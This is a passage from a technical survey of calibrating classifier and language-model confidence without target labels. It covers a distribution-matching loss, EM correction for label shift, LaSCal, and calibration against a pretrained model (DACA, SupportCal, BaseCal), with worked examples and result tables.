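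Computing the loss requires an estimate m̂(x) of the chance that the classifier's answer to x is correct. This estimate comes from a second output layer, or head, that takes in the same internal features as the original one. The head is trained on source examples to predict whether the classifier's answer is correct, while the features stay fixed. It is also calibrated on the source.

The loss sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares the head's average estimates in the two domains:

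L = Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) · |average of m̂ over source inputs in bin j − average of m̂ over target inputs in bin j|

Here nⱼ / n is the share of target inputs that fall into bin j. In the homework example, every answer has a score of 0.85, so they all fall into one bin. A perfect head gives 0.90 for arithmetic and 0.50 for history. Its average is 0.82 on the source and 0.62 on the target, so the loss is 0.20. If training changes the scores so that arithmetic and history fall into different bins, the source and target averages are equal within each bin and the loss falls to zero.

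Dong and colleagues add this loss to the classifier's ordinary log loss and scale it so that the two count about equally. Two technical problems come up in training:

- **Bins have hard edges.** A tiny change in a score usually leaves it in the same bin, so the loss gives training no direction to follow. They instead spread each answer over all the bins, with a weight proportional to exp(−(s − aⱼ)² / τ), where aⱼ is the center of bin j and τ controls the spread.
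- **Training uses small batches.** Two noisy averages will almost always differ, even if the true averages are equal, and taking the absolute value turns that noise into an apparent gap. They therefore keep running averages for each bin across batches.

This method retrains the classifier, so it can change the answers as well as the confidence. In the paper's tests of ordinary ECE, the change in accuracy ranged from −1.5 to +2.1 percentage points. The loss only brings the two reliability curves together, so the model still has to be calibrated on the source domain.

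### Can the extra head be trusted?

The head was trained only on source grades, but the loss depends on its estimates for target inputs. Under covariate shift, the true chance of a correct answer is the same function of the input in both domains, so a perfect head would also be accurate on target inputs. But its output could then be used directly as the confidence, without the loss. The loss is more useful when the head's errors on individual inputs cancel out within each bin. The source-trained predictor of Dey and colleagues depends on the same kind of cancellation.

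Errors in the same direction don't cancel. Suppose the head distinguishes arithmetic from history but not ancient history from modern history. It gives every history question 0.50, which matches the accuracy on the source. On a target where 90% of the history questions are about ancient history, the accuracy on all its history questions is 0.34. But if the classifier also gives every history question a score of 0.50, the loss is zero, so training doesn't correct the score.

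Using the classifier's own features adds another risk. If a blurry house number produces the same features as a clean handwritten 1, the classifier will predict "1" with high confidence, and the head will assign a high probability to that prediction being correct.

In 2026, Dong and colleagues compared their loss with earlier methods on image classifiers. The table gives the ECE on the target in percent, averaged over ten runs. For the digits, the source data combined the two collections not used as the target. LeNet-5 is a small network from 1998, and ViT-L is a large modern one. "Robust learning" is the method of Wang, Liu and colleagues that lowers confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

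| Target (network) | No calibration | Temp.: source | TransCal | PseudoCal | Robust learning | New loss | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (LeNet-5) | 27.3 | 27.7 | 26.9 | 9.1 | 22.3 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| USPS (LeNet-5) | 22.9 | 22.7 | 21.8 | 8.9 | 15.5 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| SVHN (LeNet-5) | 61.9 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 52.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 | 1.0 |
| Sketches (ViT-L) | 55.8 | 53.7 | 32.7 | 15.7 | 27.1 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

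SVHN is the hardest of the digit shifts, because the source has only handwritten digits and the target has photographs of house numbers. On SVHN, TransCal did slightly worse than no calibration, and PseudoCal helped only a little. The new loss did best, but its lead over robust learning was 2.2 points, and the standard deviations over the ten runs were 1.5 and 1.9 points. On handwritten digits, its lead over PseudoCal was under one point.

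An ECE of 21.5% is still about twenty times the ECE obtained with target labels. If the head had been accurate on house numbers and training had brought the loss close to zero, the target error should have been close to the much lower source error, so at least one of these conditions wasn't met.

Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from images, and some of the techniques don't transfer easily to text. For example, averaging two questions word by word doesn't produce a question. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses a different substitute for labels: whether a language model gives the same answer when asked again. The method samples a few answers to each ungraded question, records whether they agree, and pools these results over all the questions to fit a confidence score. Across 36 combinations of model and data set,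 both agreement and the fitted score tracked correctness. But if a model always gives last year's price for a stamp, its answers agree, so the method would assign a confidence close to 1 even though every answer is wrong.

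## Correcting for a changed base rate

The flu assistant's accuracy on the same target inputs was 0.86 under label shift and 0.78 under covariate shift. Importance weighting on the inputs corrects only for covariate shift, because label shift changes the probability of each label for a given input.

### A rival assumption

Label shift and covariate shift can't both hold, except in special cases such as photographs that each clearly show one class, so label shift isn't a weaker form of covariate shift. In the flu example, 60% of people in the source mentioned a fever, compared with 78% in the target. The table shows what each assumption implies about that increase.

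| | Source | Target, covariate shift | Target, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the flu | 50% | 61% | 80% |
| Flu among those who mention a fever | 75% | 75% | 92% |
| Flu among those who don't | 12.5% | 12.5% | 36% |
| Fever mentioned by those with the flu | 90% | 96% | 90% |
| Fever mentioned by those without it | 30% | 50% | 30% |

A flu outbreak is a plausible case of label shift. Label shift can also hold by design in a case-control study. For example, researchers may train a model on equal numbers of sick and healthy people, then use it on a population in which few are sick.

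Label shift doesn't hold when the subject matter changes. Suppose the hospital moves its model, which answers yes-or-no questions, from general medicine to drug interactions. The drug questions whose answer is "yes" are clearly a different mix from the general questions whose answer was "yes", but label shift requires the two mixes to be the same.

Unlabeled inputs can sometimes rule out label shift. If 90% of people with flu and 30% of people without it mention a fever, then under label shift the overall share who mention one in the target domain must lie between 30% and 90%, because only the proportion of people with flu changes. A share of 95% would therefore rule out label shift. A share of 78% is consistent with label shift but doesn't prove it, since covariate shift allows any share.

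### The correction when the base rate is known

The base rate is the share of a label in a domain. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the correction from Bayes' rule:

1. In the source, P_s(x | y) = P_s(y | x) · P_s(x) / P_s(y).
2. In the target, P_t(x | y) = P_t(y | x) · P_t(x) / P_t(y).
3. **Label shift makes the left sides equal.** Setting the right sides equal and solving for the target probability gives
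 P_t(y | x) = [P_t(y) / P_s(y)] · P_s(y | x) · [P_s(x) / P_t(x)].
4. The last factor is the same for every label, and the probabilities must add up to 1. One can therefore drop that factor and divide by the total:
 P_t(y | x) = [P_t(y) / P_s(y)] · P_s(y | x) / Σₖ [P_t(k) / P_s(k)] · P_s(k | x).

With two labels, write p for the source probability of the positive label, q for the corrected one, and π_s and π_t for the two base rates. Then

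q = p · (π_t / π_s) / [p · (π_t / π_s) + (1 − p) · (1 − π_t) / (1 − π_s)].

Suppose the model gives the positive label a score of 0.8, and that label's base rate is 0.7 in the source domain and 0.4 in the target domain. The positive label's weight is then 0.8 × 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.457 and the negative label's is 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 0.4, so the corrected probability is 0.457 / 0.857 ≈ 0.53. With the same base rates, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.30, which makes the negative label more likely.

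The correction is simpler in terms of logits:

logit(q) = logit(p) + logit(π_t) − logit(π_s).

This correction is Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an intercept set by the base rates, here −1.25. Temperature scaling can't make it because it never moves a score across 0.5.

The formula assumes that p is calibrated on the source. If the model gives 0.9 where the true source probability is 0.8, the formula returns 0.72 instead of 0.53. One should therefore fit an ordinary calibrator on the source first, then apply the formula to its output. The calibrator can use the model's score alone, because if label shift holds for the inputs, it also holds for any score computed from them.

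### Estimating the base rate from unlabeled scores

The target base rate is usually unknown. Saerens and colleagues estimate it with expectation-maximization (EM), a standard method for fitting a model when some of the data, here the labels, are missing. It alternates between correcting the probabilities and updating the base rate:

1. Start with the source base rate, π⁽⁰⁾ = π_s.
2. Correct the source-calibrated probability pᵢ of every target input with the formula above, using the current estimate π⁽ʳ⁾ as the target base rate. Call the results qᵢ.
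3. Take their average as the new estimate:
 π⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing. The final qᵢ are the corrected probabilities.

In the flu example, p is 0.75 for people who mention a fever and 0.125 for the rest. The first average is 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.125 = 0.61, which is also the share of flu under covariate shift. But if 61% of people have the flu, the probabilities should be 0.83 and 0.18, which average 0.68. The next estimates are 0.73 and 0.75, and after ten rounds the estimate is within half a percentage point of 0.80, the correct value under label shift.

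Each round either increases the likelihood of the observed target inputs or leaves it unchanged. The log-likelihood is concave in the base rates when the distribution of inputs within each label is held fixed, so any local maximum is also the global one, although Saerens and colleagues warn that the procedure could get stuck at a local maximum.

They also give a test of whether the base rate has changed at all. With Dᵢ for the denominator of the correction formula at the final estimate, the test statistic is

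G = 2 Σᵢ ln Dᵢ.

If the base rate hasn't changed, G exceeds 6.6 only about 1% of the time in large two-label samples. With 100 target users, 78 of whom mention a fever, G is 14.6. The test assumes label shift, so a change in the kinds of input could also push G above 6.6.

Saerens and colleagues trained small neural networks on three medical data sets, using equal numbers of each label, and tested them on data in which one label made up 20% of the examples. The table gives averages, in percent, over 100 networks per data set.

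| Data set | Base rate from EM (true: 20) | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, EM | Accuracy, true base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8 | 67.4 | 76.3 | 78.3 |
| Breast cancer | 18.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Liver disorders | 24.6 | 68.0 | 75.7 | 79.1 |

Temperature scaling never changes a model's answers, but correcting for a changed base rate can, and it raised accuracy by eight or nine points on two of the three data sets. In a separate test on artificial data where the base rate hadn't changed, the correction lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

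### Why the scores must be calibrated and informative

Suppose the flu assistant is overconfident on the source and gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.75 and 0.125. Even if the target is identical to the source, with 50% flu and 60% mentioning a fever, EM estimates a base rate of 62.5%. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, note that EM converges to the true base rates only if the probabilities are calibrated for every class, not just the most likely one. They also cite evidence that EM does better when it uses the average source score, here 0.58, in place of the source base rate. The estimate then at least stays at its starting value when the target matches the source.

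The scores must also be distributed differently for each label. In the homework example, if the label is whether the answer is correct, every calibrated score is 0.82. The first average is therefore 0.82 and the estimate stays there, although accuracy on the target is 0.62. If the estimate started at 0.5, it would stay at 0.5. More target questions wouldn't help, because the scores are the same whatever the accuracy.

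Confusion-matrix estimators show how this affects precision. They measure how often the classifier says "yes" to each label in the source and solve for the base rate that explains its answers in the target. The flu assistant says "yes" to 90% of people with the flu and 30% of people without it, so

π_t = (0.78 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.80.

With 400 target users, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. If the two rates were 55% and 45%, the error would be about 25 points. This method works with uncalibrated scores, but its estimates were worse than EM's on two of the three medical data sets. For diabetes, it estimated a base rate of 31.3%.

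Zhang and colleagues propose a method that relies less on calibration. It counts the most confident predictions as correct, uses the resulting class shares to adjust the next most confident prediction, adds that prediction to the count, and continues down the list. It beat EM on standard image data sets, but it would be a poor way to estimate a language model's accuracy. If every answer has a score above 0.5, "correct" is always the more likely label, so the method counts every answer as correct and estimates 100% accuracy.

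### LaSCal

Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, estimate the calibration error on the target without labels and then choose the temperature that minimizes it. To measure the error, they need the actual rate of each class c among target inputs with a given score z. Under label shift, Bayes' rule gives

P_t(Y = c | z) = ω_c · P_s(z, Y = c) / P_t(z), where ω_c = P_t(Y = c) / P_s(Y = c).

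The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the class weights ω_c. The main experiments use a confusion-matrix method with a penalty that keeps the weights stable.
2. Sort the scores for each class into bins. In each bin, multiply ω_c by the share of source examples that belong to class c and fall in that bin, and divide by the share of target inputs in the bin.
3. Compare these estimated rates with the model's probabilities, and average the gaps over the target inputs and classes.
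4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with different temperatures and keep the one with the smallest estimated error.

For example, people who have the flu and mention a fever make up 45% of the source. The weight for flu is its target rate divided by its source rate, 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. Since 78% of target users mention a fever, the estimated rate of flu among them is 1.6 × 0.45 / 0.78 = 0.92. The model's confidence of 0.75 is 17 points too low.

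Popordanoska and colleagues prove that the error estimate is consistent, meaning it converges to the true calibration error as the source and target samples grow. The proof assumes label shift, consistent class weights and a suitable number of bins. Consistency doesn't guarantee that any temperature will make the error small. In the flu example, moving 0.75 to 0.92 takes a temperature of 0.44 and moving 0.125 to 0.36 takes one of 3.5, so no single temperature corrects both.

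In tests on images of lymph-node tissue, the estimates stayed close to the true error even when the ratio of healthy to cancerous samples went from 5:1 to 1:4. With only about 1,000 examples, the estimates were too high.

The table compares LaSCal with other methods when some classes were more common than others in the source but all were equally common in the target. The measure adds up the calibration errors of all the classes and gives extra weight to large gaps, so the numbers aren't comparable with ordinary ECE. Each number is an average over four models. CIFAR-100 has photographs in 100 classes, iWildCam has pictures of wild animals from automatic cameras, and the Amazon task is to predict a review's star rating.

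| Data set | No calibration | Temp.: source | TransCal | EM after source calibration | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.5 | 28.5 | 56.4 | 26.4 | 5.9 |
| Amazon | 19.2 | 6.1 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| iWildCam | 19.4 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 19.3 | 14.7 |

LaSCal is clearly ahead only on CIFAR-100, and that result calls for some caution. Popordanoska and colleagues noticed that its temperatures there were much higher than those of other methods, and they suspect the optimization is the cause. High temperatures push the predicted probability of every class toward 1%. Predicting exactly 1% for every class would be useless, but it would be perfectly calibrated class by class when the 100 classes are equally common.

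*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) compared sixteen methods on ten two-class data sets with four kinds of classifier, using test samples with random base rates. EM with an extra round of source calibration had the best average rank for calibration error, 5.5, followed by plain EM at 5.7. LaSCal ranked 7.1 and ordinary Platt scaling 9.8. LaSCal also fell several places in the ranking by Brier score. A likely reason is that it relies on temperature, which scales the logits, while correcting for a base rate requires shifting them. But LaSCal was often much better than EM for naive Bayes, a simple classifier known for poor probabilities.

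DMCal, a new method from Moreo, came close to EM, with an average rank of 5.8. It makes a histogram of source scores for each label, finds the mixture of the two histograms that best matches the target's, and calculates the share of positives in each bin of that mixture.

The EM methods did poorly when Moreo instead simulated covariate shift by moving sentiment classifiers between film reviews and business reviews. In tests of base-rate estimation, most of the methods that did best under one kind of shift were among the worst under the other.

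### Which label has shifted?

For a language model, the label can be the class it predicts or whether its answer is correct, and label shift means something different in each case.

If the label is a class, such as flu or no flu, label shift means that the share of people with the flu changes, but people in each group describe their symptoms as before. The correction adjusts the model's class probabilities, which may change its answer. Each class has to mean the same thing in every question, so the letters A to D in a multiple-choice test don't qualify, because B stands for a different answer each time.

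If the label is correctness, label shift means that right answers have the same mix of questions and scores as before, as do wrong answers, and only the proportion of right to wrong changes. This could hold for an LLM judge that marks students' work after a long vacation, if the students make the same kinds of mistakes but more often. It fails for the homework helper, where arithmetic makes up 88% of the right answers in the source and 44% in the target. It also fails when the price of a stamp goes up. The scores stay the same, so EM's estimate of accuracy doesn't change.

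Label shift in the class doesn't imply label shift in correctness. When the share of flu rises from 50% to 80%, the assistant's accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, but the correction for the class shows that "no" is now right only 64% of the time. Applying the formula to correctness would instead raise the confidence of every answer because overall accuracy rose, taking "no" from 0.875 to 0.91.

Afrin and Shihab tested the correction on LLM judges' scores, with the correctness of an answer as the label. Using real scores, they simulated a pure label shift that lowered the share of correct answers by 25 percentage points. The Brier score was 0.233 with source-fitted Platt scaling, 0.214 with EM and 0.173 with the true base rates, so EM achieved about a third of the possible improvement. EM may have estimated the base rate poorly because the judges' scores, in the main experiments, only weakly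 separated right answers from wrong ones. On natural changes of domain, where label shift is not guaranteed, the same correction was harmful on balance.

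## Using a pretrained model as the reference

Most of the corrections so far carry something over from graded source examples, such as reweighted grades, an accuracy or a base rate. For a language model, the pretrained version can sometimes replace this source data. Developers first train a model to predict text and then post-train it, for example on sample answers and human preferences, to make it a useful assistant. The pretrained version is often better calibrated than the assistant. If it is also well calibrated on the target questions, its probabilities can replace grades in fitting the assistant's temperature.

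### What post-training does to confidence

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares models' calibration on 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training. Expected calibration error rose from 1.7% to 26.4% for Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 1.8% to 26.2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Pretraining minimizes log loss, a proper scoring rule, so overstating confidence does not improve a model's expected score. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), nearly all pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even some with a billion parameters or fewer. Later training often uses other objectives, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the answers people preferred. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, Luo and colleagues measured an ECE of 14.9% for a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on sample answers and 25.1%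 for one also trained with DPO.

Post-training can cause overconfidence even on questions unrelated to the training task. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, trained a small Llama model on the trivial task of picking the option that matched a given word, and it became overconfident on MMLU. Training it only on the format of its answers didn't have this effect. If post-training inflates confidence in roughly the same way on every subject, a single temperature might correct most of the overconfidence.

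### Matching the pretrained probabilities

He and colleagues proposed choosing the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities as close as possible to the pretrained model's:

T* = the T that minimizes (1/n) Σᵢ KL( p(xᵢ) ‖ softmax(z(xᵢ) / T) )

Here p(xᵢ) is the pretrained model's probabilities for the options of question i, and z(xᵢ) is the post-trained model's logits. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

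KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ),

is the extra log loss from reporting q when the true probabilities are p. The method is therefore ordinary temperature scaling with soft labels. Instead of "the answer is B", each question has a label such as "70% B, 20% A, 5% C, 5% D".

He et al. tested this on Llama-2-Chat 70B with only five questions per task. They put the five questions in every possible order to make 120 prompts, each showing the models four questions with answers before the fifth. The prompts therefore contained labels, although the loss didn't use any. Their method was the only one that improved on the raw confidence in every task. Fitting a temperature to the same five labeled questions sometimes made calibration worse.

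Without worked examples in the prompts, the pretrained models often put much of their probability on starting the answer with something other than an option letter, so their confidence in every letter was too low. Rescaling the letters' probabilities to add up to 1 removes that particular problem.

### Why matching overshoots

Luo and colleagues found that matching a post-trained model's confidence to the pretrained model's on all questions can make the post-trained model underconfident. This happens because the two models choose different answers to some questions, and the pretrained model's confidence on those questions is in an answer that the post-trained model didn't give.

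Suppose the hospital's model answers 100 yes-or-no questions about drug interactions. It gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 and gets 85 right. Its pretrained version gives every answer 0.75 and gets 75 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. The two agree on 80 questions and are right on 70 of those. On the other 20, the pretrained version is right 5 times and the hospital's model 15 times.

Copying the pretrained model's confidence of 0.75 would give a value 10 points too low. Luo and colleagues attribute this gap to the questions on which the two models disagree. The gap equals the share of such questions times the difference between the models' accuracies on them, here 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.10.

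KL matching does worse still. On the 20 disagreements, the pretrained version gives the hospital model's answer a probability of only 0.25. Since all the hospital model's scores are the same, the KL divergence is lowest when the new confidence equals the average,

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65,

which takes a temperature of 4.8 and is 20 points too low.

### How one question can send T to infinity

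Luo and colleagues argue that a single disagreement can have no finite best temperature. Suppose a question has k options, and the pretrained model gives the post-trained model's answer a probability below 1/k. Their proof runs as follows:

1. As T approaches 0, the post-trained model puts all its probability on its own answer. The KL divergence grows without limit, because the pretrained model gives the other options some probability.
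2. As T grows, the probabilities approach 1/k each, and the divergence approaches a finite value.
3. At any finite T, the post-trained model's answer has a probability above 1/k, while the pretrained model gives it less. Raising T always reduces this mismatch, so the best T is infinite.

The argument is sound for two options. For three or more, step 3 relies on the divergence continuing to fall as T rises, without accounting for how the probability is spread over the other options.

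Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, a paper from a different group, give the exact condition. Write β for 1/T and q for the post-trained model's probabilities at that temperature. Apart from a constant, the divergence is

ln Σₖ exp(βzₖ) − β Σₖ pₖzₖ,

and its slope in β is

Σₖ qₖzₖ − Σₖ pₖzₖ.

The slope never decreases as β grows, because its own derivative is the variance of the logits under q. At β = 0, where T is infinite, q is uniform and the slope is −m, where

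m = Σₖ pₖzₖ − (average of the zₖ).

If m is zero or negative, the divergence never falls as β rises from 0, so the best T is infinite. If m is positive, the divergence falls and then rises, so the best T is finite and unique.

For example, suppose the post-trained model's logits for four options are 3, 2, 0 and 0, which average 1.25. If the pretrained probabilities are 0.2, 0.7, 0.05 and 0.05, the pretrained model gives the post-trained model's answer less than 1/4, but m is 0.75 and the best T is about 2.2. Making all four options equally likely would be a mistake here, because the pretrained model's most likely option is a close second for the post-trained model. If the pretrained model instead puts 0.7 on the third option and 0.1 on each of the others, m is −0.75 and the best T is infinite.

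All the questions in a data set share one temperature, so a few disagreements usually raise it by only a limited amount. But when Luo and colleagues fitted Yi-1.5-9B-Chat's temperature on disagreements alone, it kept rising throughout the fitting.

### Fitting only where the models agree

Their remedy is disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA):

1. Give each ungraded target question to both models and record the probabilities of the options.
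2. Keep the questions on which both models have the same most probable option.
3. Find the T that minimizes the average KL divergence on those questions.
4. Apply that T to all the post-trained model's answers. The pretrained model is no longer needed.

In the hospital example, DACA sets T to 2.7, which brings the confidence to 0.75. This only halves the error, because the hospital's model is more accurate than its reference.

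Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, using a small set of questions from that subject. For temperature scaling with labels, they used the same questions with their correct answers. The table gives the average ECE in percent.

| Model | No calibration | DACA | Temp.: target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.7 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4 | 8.4 | 8.7 |
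| Llama-3-70B | 12.9 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 16.2 | 9.5 | 8.6 |

DACA calibrated three of the four models better than temperature scaling with labels did, probably because there were so few labels. With only a handful of labeled questions, a few lucky answers can change the fitted temperature a lot, while the pretrained model's probabilities are less erratic. Some of the remaining error is also noise, because many MMLU subjects have only 100 to 300 test questions. With ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of several percent on a test set that small.

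DACA still performed about as well as calibration with labels when more labels were available. On MedMCQA, where 30% of the questions were available for fitting, DACA cut the ECE of DeepSeek-V2-Lite from 26.6% to 1.7%, while calibration with labels cut it to 1.8%.

The reference can be a pretrained version of a different model. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4o's pretrained version, so Luo and colleagues used small open models to calibrate it. GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA fell from 21.2% to 8.0% with Llama-3-8B as the reference, 7.8% with Qwen2.5-7B and 7.0% with Gemma-3-12B. The references' own ECEs were 9.5%, 7.0% and 4.4%, so better-calibrated references gave slightly better results.

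For open-ended questions, Luo and colleagues used the self-check as the confidence score. Here, the models agree if both judge the answer right or both judge it wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DACA reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 31.0% to 5.2%. Used this way, DACA calibrates the model's confidence that an answer is right, rather than its probability of generating that answer.

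### Putting the disagreements back

Dropping every disagreement can waste a lot of data. Luo, Lin and colleagues found a median disagreement rate of 28.9% on MedMCQA and 46.7% on MathQA, a set of math word problems.

The questions DACA keeps may also be easier than those it drops. Suppose the pretrained version of the hospital's model gives a confidence of 0.80 on the 80 questions where the models agree and 0.55 on the other 20, and both models get 75 of the 100 right. DACA then sets the confidence to 0.80, which is 5 points too high. Matching on all 100 questions gives 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.73, which is 2 points too low.

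Luo, Lin and colleagues saw something similar when they gradually added disagreements back into the fit. The average ECE fell until about half were included, then rose. This suggests that DACA's temperatures tend to be too low and those from full matching too high.

SupportCal therefore gives each disagreement a weight between 0 and 1. It starts from the support that a pretrained model r gives to the post-trained model's answer ŷ:

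u_r = p_r(ŷ) / maxₖ p_r(k)

The support is 1 if ŷ is also that model's favorite, and close to 0 if the model considers ŷ far less likely than its favorite. The weight of a question is

w = 1 if the post-trained model and its own pretrained version agree,
w = u_own · c if they disagree,

where u_own is the support from that pretrained version and c is the average support from a few other pretrained models. SupportCal then chooses the T that minimizes the weighted average KL divergence from the model's own pretrained version. The other models affect only the weights.

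In the last example, u_own is 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82. If the other models' average support is 0.8, each disagreement gets a weight of 0.65 and the fitted confidence is 0.75, which is correct. In the first version of the example, where DACA's confidence was already 10 points too low, adding disagreements at any weight would increase the error.

SupportCal selects extra models of similar size from a pool, using the combination that most supports the post-trained model's answers on the disagreements. This selection favors models that happen to agree with the post-trained model, so their support is weaker evidence than it looks. The extra models can still help. On MathQA, Qwen2.5-14B had an ECE of 8.4% with u_own alone and 6.1% with either DACA or the full method.

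Likewise, the best T is finite exactly when the weighted sum Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ is positive. SupportCal doesn't guarantee a positive sum, but it tends to give less weight to questions that push T toward infinity. On MedMCQA, disagreements with a negative m had an average weight of 0.24, compared with 0.37 for those with a positive m.

The table gives the ECE in percent, with two extra models on MedMCQA and one on MathQA. CAPE averages a model's probabilities over different orderings of the options and doesn't use a reference model.

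| Data set and model | No calibration | CAPE | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, average of 12 | 31.9 | 18.0 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| MedMCQA, Gemma-3-4B | 50.4 | 28.6 | 9.2 | 2.9 |
| MedMCQA, Yi-1.5-34B | 24.9 | 4.6 | 12.8 | 10.3 |
| MathQA, average of 7 | 26.4 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| MathQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 15.6 | 2.1 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| MathQA, Yi-1.5-9B | 37.3 | 14.9 | 19.8 | 11.3 |

SupportCal beat DACA on all 19 tested combinations of model and data set, though sometimes by very little. Most of the improvement over the raw confidence comes from matching a pretrained model, which DACA already does. CAPE beat SupportCal for one of the twelve models on MedMCQA and three of the seven on MathQA. The comparison doesn't include temperature scaling with labels, so it doesn't show how much room for improvement is left.

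Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, use the disagreements differently. They compute each model's option probabilities at every layer and find the layer where the two models diverge most sharply. From that layer on, they compare how evenly each model's support for its answer is spread over the layers, and choose T partly to make the two spreads similar. On MMLU, this method reduced the ECE of Gemma-3-27B from 23.8% to 5.2%, while DACA reduced it only to 16.8%.

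### Is the reference calibrated in the new domain?

All these methods assume that the pretrained model's confidence is well calibrated on the target questions. He et al. warned that this may not hold for every model and task, and we can't check it using ungraded questions.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) test this fairly directly in *BaseCal*. They feed the post-trained model's answer to its pretrained version and use the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence, without applying a temperature. The table gives the ECE in percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All the data sets except MMLU have free-text answers.

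| Data set | Own confidence | Pretrained model's confidence | Temp.: target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 17.3 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 10.7 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| WebQuestions | 38.3 | 18.7 | 9.3 |
| Natural Questions | 45.3 | 24.6 | 4.6 |
| SQuAD | 52.6 | 29.6 | 9.1 |

The pretrained model's confidence was the better of the two on every data set. On TriviaQA and MMLU it was nearly as good as using labels, but on Natural Questions and SQuAD it was off by 25 to 30 points. All four free-text sets consist of factual questions, so a user could not easily have told from the inputs which result to expect.

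Tan and colleagues also trained a small linear map to estimate the pretrained model's confidence from the post-trained model's internal values, which avoids running both models. When they trained the map on one free-text data set and used it on another, its average ECE hardly changed, while that of a temperature fitted on labels rose by 8.9 points. The labeled temperature still had the lower average ECE after the change, because its average within a single domain was 6%, compared with about 20% for the map.

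Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, are a harder case. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* reports a similar test on five Qwen3 models. The pretrained versions' confidence in the final answers had a calibration error between 0.41 and 0.66, on a variant of ECE that gives large gaps more weight. Including the reasoning in the score lowered the error to between 0.22 and 0.33, but the AUROC was then below 0.5 for all five models, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. This is probably because these long chains of thought differ from the text the pretrained models learned from. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* also reports that pretrained models become underconfident on math when they reason step by step themselves.

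Two models can agree on an outdated answer, just as a single model can give one repeatedly. If both models learned last year's price for a stamp, DACA keeps the question and SupportCal gives it full weight.

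## When correctness on the same kind of input changes

Suppose the school switches to a new history textbook that often disagrees with the old one. The homework helper gives the same answers with the same confidence of 0.85, but its accuracy on history questions (type B) falls from 50% to 20%. With 30% arithmetic and 70% history, accuracy in the target is

0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.41.

Weighting still returns 0.62 because the two accuracies it uses, 0.90 and 0.50, come from source grades. A calibrator with a separate output for each subject does no better, since it still gives history questions 0.50. The checks on the weights don't reveal the problem either. The weights still average 1, the weighted source is still 70% history, and the effective sample size is still 39.

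In this example, weighting brings the confidence closer to the true accuracy than the unweighted 0.82, but only by luck. If the new textbook had instead raised accuracy on history to 90%, overall accuracy would be 0.90, and weighting would have lowered the confidence from 0.82 to 0.62, further from the true value.

Grading target answers would reveal the problem, but temperature scaling still couldn't fix it. No positive temperature can bring a score of 0.85 below 0.5, so the best T is infinite, and the resulting score of 0.5 is 9 points above the accuracy of 0.41. Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −2.10 lowers the score to 0.41.

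### Two proofs

Afrin and Shihab prove two limits on what is possible without target grades. They measure calibration error as ECE with unlimited data and no bins.

The first proof shows that knowing the target accuracy isn't enough. In the source, half the answers have a score of 1/4 and half have a score of 3/4, and the scores are perfectly calibrated, so overall accuracy is 1/2. Now take two targets with the same scores:

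- In target A, nothing has changed. The calibration error is 0.
- In target B, answers with a score of 1/4 are right 3/4 of the time, and answers with a score of 3/4 are right 1/4 of the time. Overall accuracy is still 1/2, but the calibration error is ½ · |3/4 − 1/4| + ½ · |1/4 − 3/4| = 1/2.

UTDC rescales each bin's accuracy by the ratio of target to source accuracy. It would fail here even with a perfect accuracy estimate, because the ratio is 1 in both targets. It would therefore leave the scores unchanged, which is correct in A but 50 points off at every score in B.

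The second proof covers every method that uses graded source examples and ungraded target inputs:

1. Let all target answers share one input and one score. In target A they are right with probability 1/4, and in target B with probability 3/4.
2. The source grades and the ungraded target data are the same in both cases, so the method outputs the same number q.
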